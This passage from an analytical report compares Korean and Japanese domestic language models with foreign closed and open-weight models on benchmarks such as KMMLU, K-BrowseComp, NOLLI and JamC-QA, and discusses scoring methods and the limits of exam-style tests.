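These figures are hard to reconcile with the classification of errors. GPT-5.4 attributed only about a fifth of the Korean models' errors on the new questions to missing knowledge, yet supplying three facts removed between 48% and 63% of the errors, depending on the model. Either the classification understates missing knowledge, or the facts do more than fill gaps. I think the facts' additional effect is at least part of the explanation, because they also show the model which rules are relevant, which is a large part of applying them.

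The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and K-EXAONE shrinks from 45 points to 16 once both have the facts, and to 8 with the explanation. However, the first column does not reliably rank closed and Korean models. Nearly all the starting questions were ones that at least two of the three Korean models had got wrong, which puts those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI models wrote and screened the new questions, which may favour GPT-6.1 Sol. Aya Expanse has no reasoning mode, and the scoring program could not find an answer in about 16% of its replies.

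Harder application also affects some models more than others. On the 30 matched sets, A.X K1 fell from 51.7% to 21.7% between the two harder levels, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both. Of the eight models, only A.X K1's score fell by a statistically significant amount.

Giving the models facts and explanations helped least with language. With both, the Korean models scored 88% to 96% on questions derived from KMMLU-Redux but 75% to 87% on those derived from CLIcK, most of which test language. A developer can paste a statute into a prompt but cannot supply an intuitive grasp of Korean in a comparable way.

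### Two models with the same total

Two hypothetical models, Fluent and Local, get the same score on a balanced test. Fluent writes excellent Korean but does poorly on questions about Korean law and institutions. Local answers the legal questions well but has a weaker command of Korean. The two perform equally well on general knowledge and reasoning.

| Ability | Fluent | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Command of Korean | 80% | 40% |
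| Local facts | 40% | 80% |
| General knowledge | 70% | 70% |
| Reasoning | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 65% | 65% |

If $w_{\text{language}}$ and $w_{\text{local}}$ are the shares of a test's questions that measure the first two abilities, the difference between the totals, in percentage points, is

$$S_{\text{Fluent}} - S_{\text{Local}} = 40\,(w_{\text{language}} - w_{\text{local}})$$

On a pure language test like KoBALT, Fluent scores 80% and Local scores 40%, but Local leads by the same margin on a test of Korean law. Both score 70% on a translated test of general knowledge.

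CLIcK has 650 language questions and 1,345 culture questions, so counting every question equally gives culture about twice the weight of language, and Local wins by 67% to 53%. If the testers average the language and culture scores instead, both models get 60%.

The better choice depends on the job. Fluent is the obvious choice for drafting letters to customers. Local scores higher on legal questions, but a buyer who can connect the model to a database of current statutes might still prefer Fluent, since the KLEAR results suggest that supplied facts can make up for much of a model's missing knowledge.

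### Do exam scores predict what users want?

People use chatbots to write emails, explain contracts or summarise meetings, and hardly ever to answer multiple-choice questions. A model could pass many licence exams and still write stilted Korean. There is little evidence on whether exam scores predict performance on everyday tasks, and the findings conflict.

The most direct Korean evidence in favour comes from KoBALT. Shin and colleagues had 95 annotators choose between models' responses and turned the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets the probability that annotators prefer its response to that of model $j$ at

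$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

The KoBALT paper reports a correlation of 0.638 between KoBALT scores and human judgements "for the best-performing model". The paper calls this correlation strong, but it accounts for only about 41% of the variation (0.638²). KoBALT is also a test of language, so the result doesn't show that people prefer models with high scores in law or accountancy.

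*Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of a public ranking of Korean models, which used five tests, four of them translated from English and all scored by likelihood. Submissions peaked in late 2023 and fell to 123 in July 2024. The team, which included Upstage staff, attributes the decline to dissatisfaction with the gap between scores and real performance. The paper includes a reply from one highly ranked model that mixes symbols and languages in awkward phrases.

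The second version added three tests in which models write out their answers: maths problems, following instructions, and responding to emotional situations. Scores on the old tests correlated at only 0.36 with scores on these. This is weaker evidence against exams than it seems, because the method of marking may explain much of the difference. Within the new version, the likelihood-scored tests correlated with the written ones at just 0.33. The written tests also don't measure user preference, and one is a translated maths set.

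An exam score is a poor substitute for having users compare a general assistant's replies, but it directly measures part of what specialised work requires. A model that doesn't know Korean pharmacy law will make mistakes about it however well it writes, and an exam can reveal that gap before a pharmacist relies on the model. Passing shows much less than failing, because most of the questions require only recall and none involves a real customer.

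## Results in Korean

Since early 2024, Korean researchers have repeatedly tested closed foreign models and domestic models on the same questions. The tests became harder as the models improved, so scores from 2024 can't be compared with scores from 2025, and the gaps between models on the same test are more informative.

### KMMLU, early 2024

To build KMMLU, Son and colleagues collected 371,002 exam questions from the web and removed duplicates and damaged entries, which left 243,777. Nearly all of these came from licence exams, with a few thousand from the civil service aptitude test and a few hundred from the university entrance exam. For the test, the team chose the questions that human candidates had most often got wrong. Candidates averaged 62.6% on the exams with available results, but that average includes the easier questions, so a model that scores 60% on KMMLU may be better than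 the average candidate.

Two of the authors also read 450 KMMLU questions and 570 from a GPT-4 translation of MMLU. They judged the wording natural in 98.4% of the KMMLU questions and 86.1% of the translated ones. Knowledge of Korea was necessary for 20.4% of the KMMLU questions and none of the translated ones. The team compared the model rankings from both tests with one based on 3,253 votes from a Korean site where people choose between chatbots' replies. The rank correlation was 0.94 for KMMLU and 0.86 for the translation. Both are high, and the difference amounts to a few models changing rank.

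Each model received five solved questions and then had to answer a new one without any working. The last column of the table gives scores on 1,305 questions that the team picked by hand because they require knowledge of Korea.

| Model | Whole test | Science and engineering (STEM) | Humanities and social sciences | Korea-specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.95% | 59.95% | 63.69% | 51.21% |
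| HyperCLOVA X | 53.40% | 50.82% | 59.71% | 50.00% |
| Qwen-72B | 50.83% | 50.69% | 54.39% | 42.56% |
| Gemini Pro | 50.18% | 51.30% | 49.87% | 40.83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.47% | 44.64% | 40.54% | 35.36% |

HyperCLOVA X came second overall. On the Korea-specific questions it almost caught up with GPT-4, because its score was only 3.4 points lower than on the whole test, while the other four models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points. The paper doesn't give scores for the remaining, general questions, but they can be estimated. Suppose the 1,305 questions are typical of the fifth of KMMLU that requires knowledge of Korea. GPT-4's overall lead of 6.55 points is then a weighted average of its lead of 1.21 points on those questions and its lead $g$ on all the others:

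$$6.55 = 0.204 \times 1.21 + 0.796 \times g$$

This gives a $g$ of about 7.9 points. Most of GPT-4's lead therefore came from general knowledge and calculation, which make up about four fifths of the test.

HyperCLOVA X led in two subjects, Korean history and criminal law. On the 100-question history test, it scored 44% against GPT-4's 35%. GPT-4 led in most other subjects, by margins ranging from half a point in taxation to 22 points in accounting. The team found 73 local questions that every model got wrong. Of these, 31 concerned a single law on private security companies that the legislature has amended often. Another 23 used the phrase "our country" without naming Korea, which is harder to interpret for a model trained on little Korean text.

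HyperCLOVA X was also the only model that consistently benefited from reasoning before it answered. Son and colleagues tested this on 4,104 questions that at least one of four closed models had got wrong. With written reasoning, HyperCLOVA X's score rose from 17.1% to 27.1%, with gains in all four subject groups. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score fell from 30.5% to 25.3%, because although it improved in science and engineering, it dropped from 33.4% to 19.7% in the humanities and social sciences. The researchers suspect that models trained mainly on other languages gave faulty explanations of Korean topics.

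The way the team chose these questions may account for part of the gain. HyperCLOVA X was one of the four models used to select them, so the set contains many questions it had already got wrong. A second attempt by any method would probably raise its score. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was also one of the four and its score hardly changed. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used to select the questions, scored higher on them without reasoning than HyperCLOVA X did with reasoning.

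### Professional exams, 2025

Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o check all of KMMLU, and it flagged 7.66% of the questions as faulty, for example because the text gave away the answer or was too unclear to answer. The team built two replacement tests.

KMMLU-Redux has 2,587 questions from 100 technical qualification exams, which are open only to people with a degree or long industry experience. The team corrected or removed faulty questions and dropped those that most of the small models they tested could answer. Two of these small models were LG's, so this filter, if anything, made the test slightly harder for LG's larger model.

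KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 questions from the most recent exams for 14 professions, including medicine, law, patents and customs. The questions come directly from the government's published exam papers, and its developers plan to replace them every year.

The protocol also changed. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the models reasoned in writing before choosing a letter. The instructions were in Korean, except for some reasoning models that did better with English instructions. The third column of the table combines all 5,409 questions.

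| Model | Redux | Pro | Both | Licences passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (closed) | 81.14% | 78.09% | 79.55% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning (closed) | 79.36% | 77.70% | 78.49% | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Chinese, open-weight) | 78.51% | 71.33% | 74.76% | 7 |
| o4-mini (closed, fast tier) | 75.80% | 69.65% | 72.59% | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning (Chinese, open-weight) | 74.49% | 68.22% | 71.22% | 6 |
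| EXAONE 4.0 32B, reasoning (Korean, open-weight) | 72.71% | 67.67% | 70.08% | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning (Chinese, open-weight) | 68.77% | 61.14% | 64.79% | 3 |

EXAONE 4.0 scored 9.5 points below o1, but it beat Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, by 5.3 points and came within about a point of a Qwen model seven times as large. Its lead over Qwen3-32B was 3.9 points on the technical questions and 6.5 on the professional ones, where Korean law matters more. One would expect this difference if EXAONE's main strength were knowledge of Korea, but the evidence comes from one pair of models on a test made largely by researchers at LG, which develops EXAONE.

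EXAONE 4.0 and DeepSeek R1 were the only open-weight models to pass the customs broker exam. Most of the other licensing exams that open-weight models passed were in medicine. None of the leading models, open or closed, passed the judicial scrivener or public accountant exams, the two that Claude failed.

Reasoning was no longer a particular strength of the Korean model, EXAONE. Reasoning raised its combined score by 7.8 points, but the smaller Qwen3-14B gained just as much.

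### Searching the Korean web, June 2026

Both exam tests check what a model remembers. Many assistants can also search the web, which could in principle make up for missing local knowledge. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 questions that native speakers wrote by hand. Each question is hard to answer with a direct search, but the answer is easy to check. One is about a poem in question 29 of a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. The model has to identify the poet, find the tenth collection published during the poet's lifetime and give the title of its thirteenth poem. The answer is 위로 솟구치는 꽃들 ("Flowers Rising Upward").

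Every model used the same search service and could make up to ten searches per question. GPT-5.4 mini extracted each final answer and compared it with the correct one. The team ran each model once.

| Model | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 45.67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed, fast tier | 30.67% |
| GLM-5.1 | Chinese, open-weight | 30.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Chinese, open-weight | 30.00% |
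| Gemma 4 31B | American, open-weight | 23.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed, fast tier | 11.33% |
| K-EXAONE | Korean, open-weight | 10.33% |
| A.X 4.0 | Korean, open-weight | 5.33% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B | Korean, open-weight | 2.33% |

K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters and was LG's entry in the first round of the state contest. It answered 31 of the 300 questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 137. Size can't explain the whole gap, since the much smaller Gemma 4 31B answered 70.

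The Korean models, too, probably struggled more with carrying out a long task than with knowledge of Korea. Lee and colleagues examined the failures and found that some models stopped searching too early or produced malformed requests to the search tool. Others found the right Korean pages but then lost track of the candidates or of one of the conditions. These weaknesses would lower a model's score in any language.

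Foreign models also had trouble with the Korean questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have reported scores of 84.4% and 83.4% on BrowseComp, the English test the Korean one was modeled on. Some of the drop may come from the ten-search limit and from differences in difficulty between the two tests, so it doesn't measure how much harder the Korean web is to search.

Lee and colleagues also had Claude write 100 further questions and kept only those that two fast-tier models from OpenAI and Google could not answer. GPT-5.5 got 26% of these right and K-EXAONE 13%, a much smaller gap. But selecting questions that OpenAI's smaller model fails is likely to lower the larger one's score as well, so the 300 handwritten questions give a fairer comparison.

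### Puzzles in Korean and English, August 2026

If Korean models have trouble with long tasks in general, they should have it in English too. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this with logic puzzles. It uses programs to generate 15 types of puzzle, and every puzzle has exactly one solution. For eight of the types, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, the same program generates English and Korean versions with the same settings. Two more types use letters, so their English and Korean versions differ, and five exist only in Korean. This makes 25 tasks with 300 puzzles each.

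The team adjusted the difficulty until Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved roughly 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium and 25% of the hard. A program, rather than a model judge, compared each model's final answer with the solution. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens per puzzle.

| Model | All 25 tasks | Matched puzzles, English | Matched puzzles, Korean | Cipher, English | Cipher, Korean |
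|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.3% | 79.6% | 77.4% | 93.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.6% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.3% | 56.3% | 55.4% | 66.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.4% | 58.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% | 0.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 25.1% | 30.9% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Solar Open 100B | 14.1% | 14.7% | 17.4% | 21.3% | 0.0% |

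The overall average includes ten English tasks. Averaging only the 15 Korean tasks gives about 84% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Qwen3.5-27B, 21% for EXAONE 4.0 and 14% for Solar Open, the same order as in the overall average.

On the matched puzzles, EXAONE 4.0 solved almost the same share in English as in Korean, and so did nearly every other model. This shows that the Korean models' problem was not the language. Apart from three models that solved hardly any puzzles, the differences ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean, for Solar Open, to 5.0 points in favour of English. Qwen3.5-27B clearly outperformed EXAONE in both languages, but it is a newer model, so this doesn't show that Alibaba was better than LG at the same point in time.

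KT's Mi:dm 2.0 scored even lower, at 2.0% overall, though this may slightly understate its ability because its output was limited to 14,336 tokens per puzzle. One of the paper's authors works at KT.

#### Tasks below the syllable

Korean writing groups letters, called jamo, into square blocks that each represent a syllable. The block 날 (*nal*, "day") consists of the jamo ㄴ, ㅏ and ㄹ. A computer usually stores the block as a single character, and a model's tokenizer may combine several blocks into one token. The model therefore doesn't receive the jamo separately and has to learn which ones each block contains.

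Korean Cipher, in which the model decodes an encrypted text, depends on knowing how jamo (letters) combine into syllable blocks. As a simplified example, suppose decoding requires moving the first consonant of 날 one place forward in the alphabet, from ㄴ to ㄷ. The model has to split the block into its jamo, replace the first one and join them again, which gives 달 (*dal*, "moon"). In the English version, it only has to replace one letter with another.

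EXAONE 4.0 and Solar Open solved some of the English ciphers but none of the Korean ones. Foreign models also did worse in Korean. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped the most, from 74.3% in English to 5.7% in Korean. Among the models that could solve the English ciphers, only GPT-5.5 did about equally well in both languages.

Choi and colleagues then tested the steps separately, using 150 puzzles in which models take blocks apart, change the jamo and put them back together. When the jamo were already separated and the models only had to shift them, 12 models averaged 97.9%. The average was 26.7% when they had to split the blocks before shifting, and 28.2% when they started with separated jamo but had to join them after shifting. So the models could follow the rule but could not reliably convert between blocks and jamo, which Korean children learn to do when they start to read.

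Training on more Korean text evidently did not fix this weakness in LG's or Upstage's models. A tokenizer adapted to Korean might make it worse, since each token would then cover more jamo, but the study did not test that. The weakness matters for spelling, rhymes and word games, but much less for summarising contracts.

#### Names for relatives

One of the Korean-only tasks depends on local knowledge. The model must follow a chain of family relations through a conversation and give the correct Korean term for the person. For example, Korean has different words for a father's older brother (백부) and his younger brother (숙부), and the puzzle doesn't define them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69.0% right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 63.3%, and GPT-5.5, otherwise the best model, got only 45.7%.

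The Korean models EXAONE 4.0 and Solar Open both did worse on this task than on the matched Korean puzzles, where they scored 30.2% and 17.4% respectively. The task can't show whether they don't know the terms or know them but lose track of the conversation, which contains up to 112 irrelevant remarks at the hardest level.

### The Seoul National University suite, October 2026

*Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes the broadest recent comparison, a suite of 9,396 questions from Seoul National University. All six parts of the suite have well-known English counterparts. The researchers used three methods to create the Korean versions: translating and localising with expert review, writing new material in Korean, and combining adaptation of the English test with redesign for Korean.

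Two of the English tests show why translation alone would not work. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Korean sentences normally end with a verb, so translated passages would usually test a different kind of word. SNU developed its own test, Ko-LAMBADA, according to the web page for its *Thunder-LLM Korean Benchmark Suite*. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, includes requests to write in capital letters, which the Korean alphabet does not have.

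Seo (서, 2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, reported the results for the news site iNews24. The test had seven areas, counting the easy and hard levels of science separately. The researchers used generative scoring for all models. In science, common sense and literature, the models had to write out one of the given options. The other areas had their own criteria, such as whether a reply followed the instructions.

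| Area | Best foreign model | Best domestic model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7, 99.12 | Kanana 2, 95.41 | 3.71 |
| Instruction following | Gemma 4 31B, 85.02 | Kanana 2, 76.58 | 8.44 |
| Advanced science | GPT-5.5, 97.77 | Kanana 2, 88.52 | 9.25 |
| Literary context | Claude Opus 4.7, 98.76 | Mi:dm 2.0 Base, 86.65 | 12.11 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.5, 96.29 | A.X 4.0 Light, 82.18 | 14.11 |
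| Understanding emotions | Claude Opus 4.7, 79.23 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 61.06 | 18.17 |
| Common sense | Claude Opus 4.7, 93.37 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 69.77 | 23.60 |

A foreign model came first in every area, but four Korean companies each had the best domestic model in at least one. Kanana 2, from the internet company Kakao, was the best domestic model in three areas. The best choice for a buyer who wants a Korean model therefore depends on the task.

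The open-weight Gemma 4 31B had the highest score in instruction following, ahead of the closed models GPT-5.5 (81.09) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.55). Claude scored only three points more than Kanana 2. Gemma is about the same size as EXAONE 4.0 32B, so a small model can compete at instruction following.

The gap in common sense is even wider than it looks. The English original, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. In the classic example of such a problem, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too big, and the model has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. There are two options, so guessing gives 50%. If the Korean version works the same way, EXAONE covered about 40% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and Claude about 87%.

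The choice of models limits what these results show. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were recent flagships, whereas Hong and colleagues had already tested EXAONE 4.0 in 2025. Most of the domestic models were also much smaller than those Korean companies were building by then. SK Telecom, for example, took part with A.X 4.0, although it had published the 688-billion-parameter A.X K2 in the summer. The suite shows that foreign flagships outperformed these Korean models, but not how far ahead they were of Korea's best.

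### The newest models on both sides

By August 2026 the state contest had four new Korean models: Motif 3 from the start-up Motif Technologies, Solar Open 2, A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0. None of them was in the tests above. The ministry commissioned the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare them on its general index, which combines nine tests in subjects such as coding, science and office work and doesn't measure Korean in particular. In *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, Seo (서, 2026) gives the scores as 47 for Motif 3, 37 for Solar Open 2, 35 for A.X K2 and 31 for K-EXAONE 2.0. LG, which makes K-EXAONE, had the best benchmark score in the contest's first round but the lowest on this index. The best Korean model in an older test may therefore no longer be the best available.

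The developers' own reports include Korean results for the new models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Solar Open 2 the highest Korean average of the models it compares, but the closed ones among them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, are fast-tier models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* ranks A.X K2 first on SK Telecom's own Korean test in common sense, narrowly ahead of Qwen3.5, and in instruction following, narrowly ahead of GLM-5.1. A fair test of the current models would give the four new Korean models and the latest closed flagships the same Korean questions.

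### Where domestic models came nearest and furthest

In the Seoul National University results, domestic models trailed by the fewest percentage points in basic science and the most in common sense. But differences in points are necessarily small when both scores are close to 100%, and the order of the categories changes when error rates are compared instead. In basic science, Kanana 2 got 4.59% wrong and Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.88% wrong, a ratio of about five, and the ratio in common sense was also close to five. By this measure, domestic models were closest in instruction following, where the best one failed about 1.6 times as often as Gemma, and furthest behind in literary context, where the ratio was nearly eleven.

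The number of mistakes often matters more to a buyer than the difference in points. If staff have to correct every wrong answer, a model that makes five times as many mistakes creates about five times as much work, even when both models score above 95%.

The smallest gap on any sizeable set of questions was in 2024, when HyperCLOVA X scored 1.2 points below GPT-4 on KMMLU's Korea-specific questions. HyperCLOVA X's lead in Korean history remains the clearest case of a domestic model beating a closed flagship in these tests. The largest gaps were on tasks with many steps that depend on each other. GPT-5.5 led the best Korean model by 35 points in web search and by 60 in the *NOLLI* puzzles.

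These results suggest that a Korean model has the best chance against a closed one on short questions about Korean law, history or institutions, where the answer depends more on having learned the right fact than on long reasoning. They don't prove that the gap grew between 2024 and 2026, because both the tests and the models changed.

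## Results in other languages

In Korean, foreign flagship models lead overall, and domestic models come closest to them on questions about Korea. Japanese is the most similar case for checking whether this pattern holds in other languages, because Japan also has several domestic developers and researchers there test those developers' models alongside closed ones.

### Japanese

The Swallow Project, a team at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the national research institute AIST, trains foreign open-weight models further on Japanese text and also tests other developers' models. Its *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2* gives average scores from August 2025 on five tasks in Japanese: exam questions from many subjects, graduate-level science, mathematics, programming, and JEMHopQA, which tests knowledge of Japan. Scores run from 0 to 1.

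OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 0.891, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.823. Swallow's own models did worse, which the team attributes to their lack of a reasoning mode and to the fact that only one of the five tasks tested knowledge. On that task, Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B scored 0.658, slightly higher than the 0.635 scored by gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model. Since gpt-oss-120b ranked sixth on the overall average, its lower score on Japanese knowledge fits the Korean pattern.

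The other four tasks have English counterparts, and the leading models scored almost the same on maths and science in both languages. The *NOLLI* puzzles gave a similar result for Korean. The average therefore mostly measures abilities that a model can transfer from English.

An earlier version of the leaderboard used likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and didn't let models reason in writing. This understated the maths and science scores of one small DeepSeek reasoning model by as much as 30 points. In the current version, models get no solved examples, reason before answering, and are scored only on the final answer.

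The tasks keep changing too, so averages from different dates can't be compared. According to the Swallow Project's change log, the team replaced JEMHopQA in October 2025, added translation in February 2026, and dropped a maths test in May 2026 because scores had reached the ceiling. The Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) gives its new 120-billion-parameter model an average of 0.642, compared with GPT-5's earlier 0.891, but the newer average includes translation scores, which count exact matches with a reference text and are low even for good translations. A model that scored 0.80 on five ordinary tasks and 0.25 on two translation tasks would average 0.64. The team places GPT-OSS Swallow near GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's fast-tier model.

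#### Knowledge of Japan

JEMHopQA's replacement is a native benchmark with 2,309 multiple-choice questions, which Oka, Shibata and Yoshida (2026) introduced in *JamC-QA*. One question is about which film contains the line "狂った世で気が狂うなら気は確かだ" (roughly, "In a mad world, going mad is sane"). The options are four Akira Kurosawa films, and the answer is *Ran*.

The *Dataset Card for JamC-QA* lists scores for ten open-weight models. These are two of the Japanese ones and the two best-known foreign ones:

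| Model | All questions | Culture | Regional identity | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-8x70B (Japanese) | 72.5% | 71.4% | 76.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B (Japanese, built on Llama) | 69.7% | 68.9% | 58.9% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (American) | 57.1% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Chinese) | 52.7% | 52.2% | 42.6% | 56.2% |

Sarashina2 leads Llama 3.1 405B by 15 points overall and by 28 on regional identity, but the two are practically level on law. Swallow leads both by about 15 points on law but is well behind Sarashina2 on regional identity. Oka and colleagues found the same split more widely. Models that developers had adapted from a foreign base did best on administrative and legal questions, while models trained from scratch did well on local and cultural ones. Local knowledge therefore involves more than one ability, and a tourist office and a law firm could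 reasonably choose different Japanese models.

SB Intuitions, which develops Sarashina, also publishes the test. The card supports only part of the Korean pattern. Japanese models scored higher than foreign open-weight models on knowledge of Japan, but the card lists no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, for comparison.

A small, informal comparison from Japan's National Institute of Informatics does include a closed model (NII, 2025). It used jculture, a set of questions about Japanese culture, such as the size of a *shinsho*, a standard paperback format. Human judges gave the institute's own LLM-jp-3 an average of 2.69 and GPT-4 2.65. The scores are about as close as those of HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4 on KMMLU's Korea-specific questions, and the comparison has the same limitation, since its GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. A model judge gave LLM-jp-3 a clear lead in the same comparison,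 2.75 to 2.29.

#### The bar exam

Law was a strong subject for Swallow on JamC-QA, but closed reasoning models did better on a harder legal test. In *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) split multiple-choice questions from ten years of the Japanese bar exam into 3,464 true-or-false statements. More than half concern the Civil Code, and the rest concern the Penal Code and the Constitution. The team gave 26 models the same instruction, which was to output only 1 if the statement is correct or 0 if it is not.

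The score is F1, which depends on how well a model identifies the true statements:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of true statements marked true, $FP$ the number of false statements marked true, and $FN$ the number of true statements marked false. About 47.6% of the statements are true. A program that marked every statement true would have no false negatives and would score $0.952 / 1.476 \approx 0.645$ without knowing any law. F1 scores in the 0.6s are therefore weak evidence that a model knows the law.

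| Model | Type | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning | Closed | 0.814 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.794 | 0.783 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no reasoning | Closed | 0.602 | 0.799 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Closed | 0.055 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.724 | 0.731 |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B | Japanese, open-weight | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Chinese, open-weight | 0.707 | 0.716 |
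| Llama 3.3 70B | American, open-weight | 0.678 | 0.620 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | Japanese, open-weight | 0.582 | 0.244 |

With four solved examples in the prompt, the best closed model led the best Japanese model, Swallow, by 0.13. Reasoning accounts for a good part of that gap. Swallow had no reasoning mode and tied with GPT-4.1, which also lacks one. Claude Opus 4.1 still led Swallow with reasoning switched off, but by only about half as much.

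Some of the lowest scores reflect the format of the replies rather than knowledge of law. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote its answer and then an explanation, and the scoring program counted every such reply as a 0. Only 2.7% of its replies were a bare number. Adding four examples fixed this and raised its score from 0.055 to 0.751. The examples had the opposite effect on LLM-jp-3.1 13B, which answered the question and then went on to write about cash and extortion, the topic of the last example. Swallow's much higher score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples is therefore not good evidence that it knows more Japanese law.

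#### Conversation, grammar and images

Japanese models have outscored closed flagship models on one prominent test, the Japanese version of MT-Bench. The test consists of short conversations on tasks such as writing, role-play and programming, and a language model grades the replies. GPT-OSS Swallow 120B scored 0.916 in February 2026, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 0.906 and GPT-5.1 at 0.897.

The Swallow team doesn't treat this as a real lead, because the best models now score too close together for the test to separate them. There were already signs of this in August 2025, when the small gpt-oss-20b scored higher than GPT-5, though few people would call it the better model.

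LLM-jp-4, which Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) released in April 2026, also beat a closed model on Japanese MT-Bench. NII reports scores out of 10, judged by GPT-5.4, of 7.82 for the larger version and 7.29 for GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. On llm-jp-eval, a collection of Japanese tasks with fixed answers, LLM-jp-4 was only about level with two small foreign open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, according to the project summary in ABCI's *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) uses the same two models for its foreign comparisons.

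PLaMo 3.0 Prime comes from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. In *PLaMo 3.0 Prime β版をリリースしました*, Imamura compares the trial version with Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, but not with any closed model. PLaMo was ahead in following instructions in both Japanese and English, though its lead on the Japanese test is less impressive because Preferred Networks designed that test and built training data around it. PLaMo was about level on Japanese MT-Bench and far behind in competition maths, graduate-level science, and long tasks that require choosing among several tools. Korean models showed a similar pattern, doing best at following instructions and worst on tasks with many dependent steps.

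PLaMo also reasons mostly in English, which Imamura attributes to its training data. Given a river-crossing puzzle in Japanese, it reasoned at length in English and then answered in Japanese. The company is considering retraining it to reason in Japanese, which would use fewer tokens.

The only close test of whether domestic models have a better command of their language had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) tested whether models could tell what follows from sentences that compare things. Swallow did better than Llama, the model it builds on, but GPT-4o did best. GPT-4o still failed on presuppositions that Japanese comparatives carry and English ones don't, so its lead didn't come from mastering features specific to Japanese.

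The results on image tasks are closer to the Korean pattern. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90% on all seven tasks in *JAMMEval* (2026), though it was the only model with reasoning switched on. The Japanese model Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B beat models of about its own size on the tasks involving Japanese culture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, beat one closed model, GPT-5.1, at reading Japanese text in documents and pictures.

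The top models have little room left to score higher in the broad rankings. In Artificial Analysis' *Japanese Language* ranking, versions of Gemini and Claude hold the first five places, with scores of 93 or 94. Weights & Biases responded to the same problem by adding categories for application building and safety to its *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4*.

#### The government's own comparison

The most useful Japanese evidence for a buyer may come from blind comparisons, in which users judge two replies without knowing which model wrote which, rather than from exam questions. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* reports that the government planned several rounds of these comparisons between September and November 2026 for Gennai, its AI service for staff. Gennai opened to about 100,000 employees in May, and the domestic models on trial include PLaMo 2.0 Prime, Fujitsu's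 Takane 32B and NTT Data's tsuzumi 2.

According to the timetable in the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), a summary of the results will come out in winter 2026, and the government will buy the best domestic models from the 2027 fiscal year. The agency's argument for domestic models is that they fit Japanese vocabulary, culture and values. Blind judgements by officials would test that claim more directly than maths problems or bar exam questions. However, the agency also wants to create steady demand for domestic AI, so a decision to buy a model won't by itself show that officials preferred it to Claude.

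### Chinese

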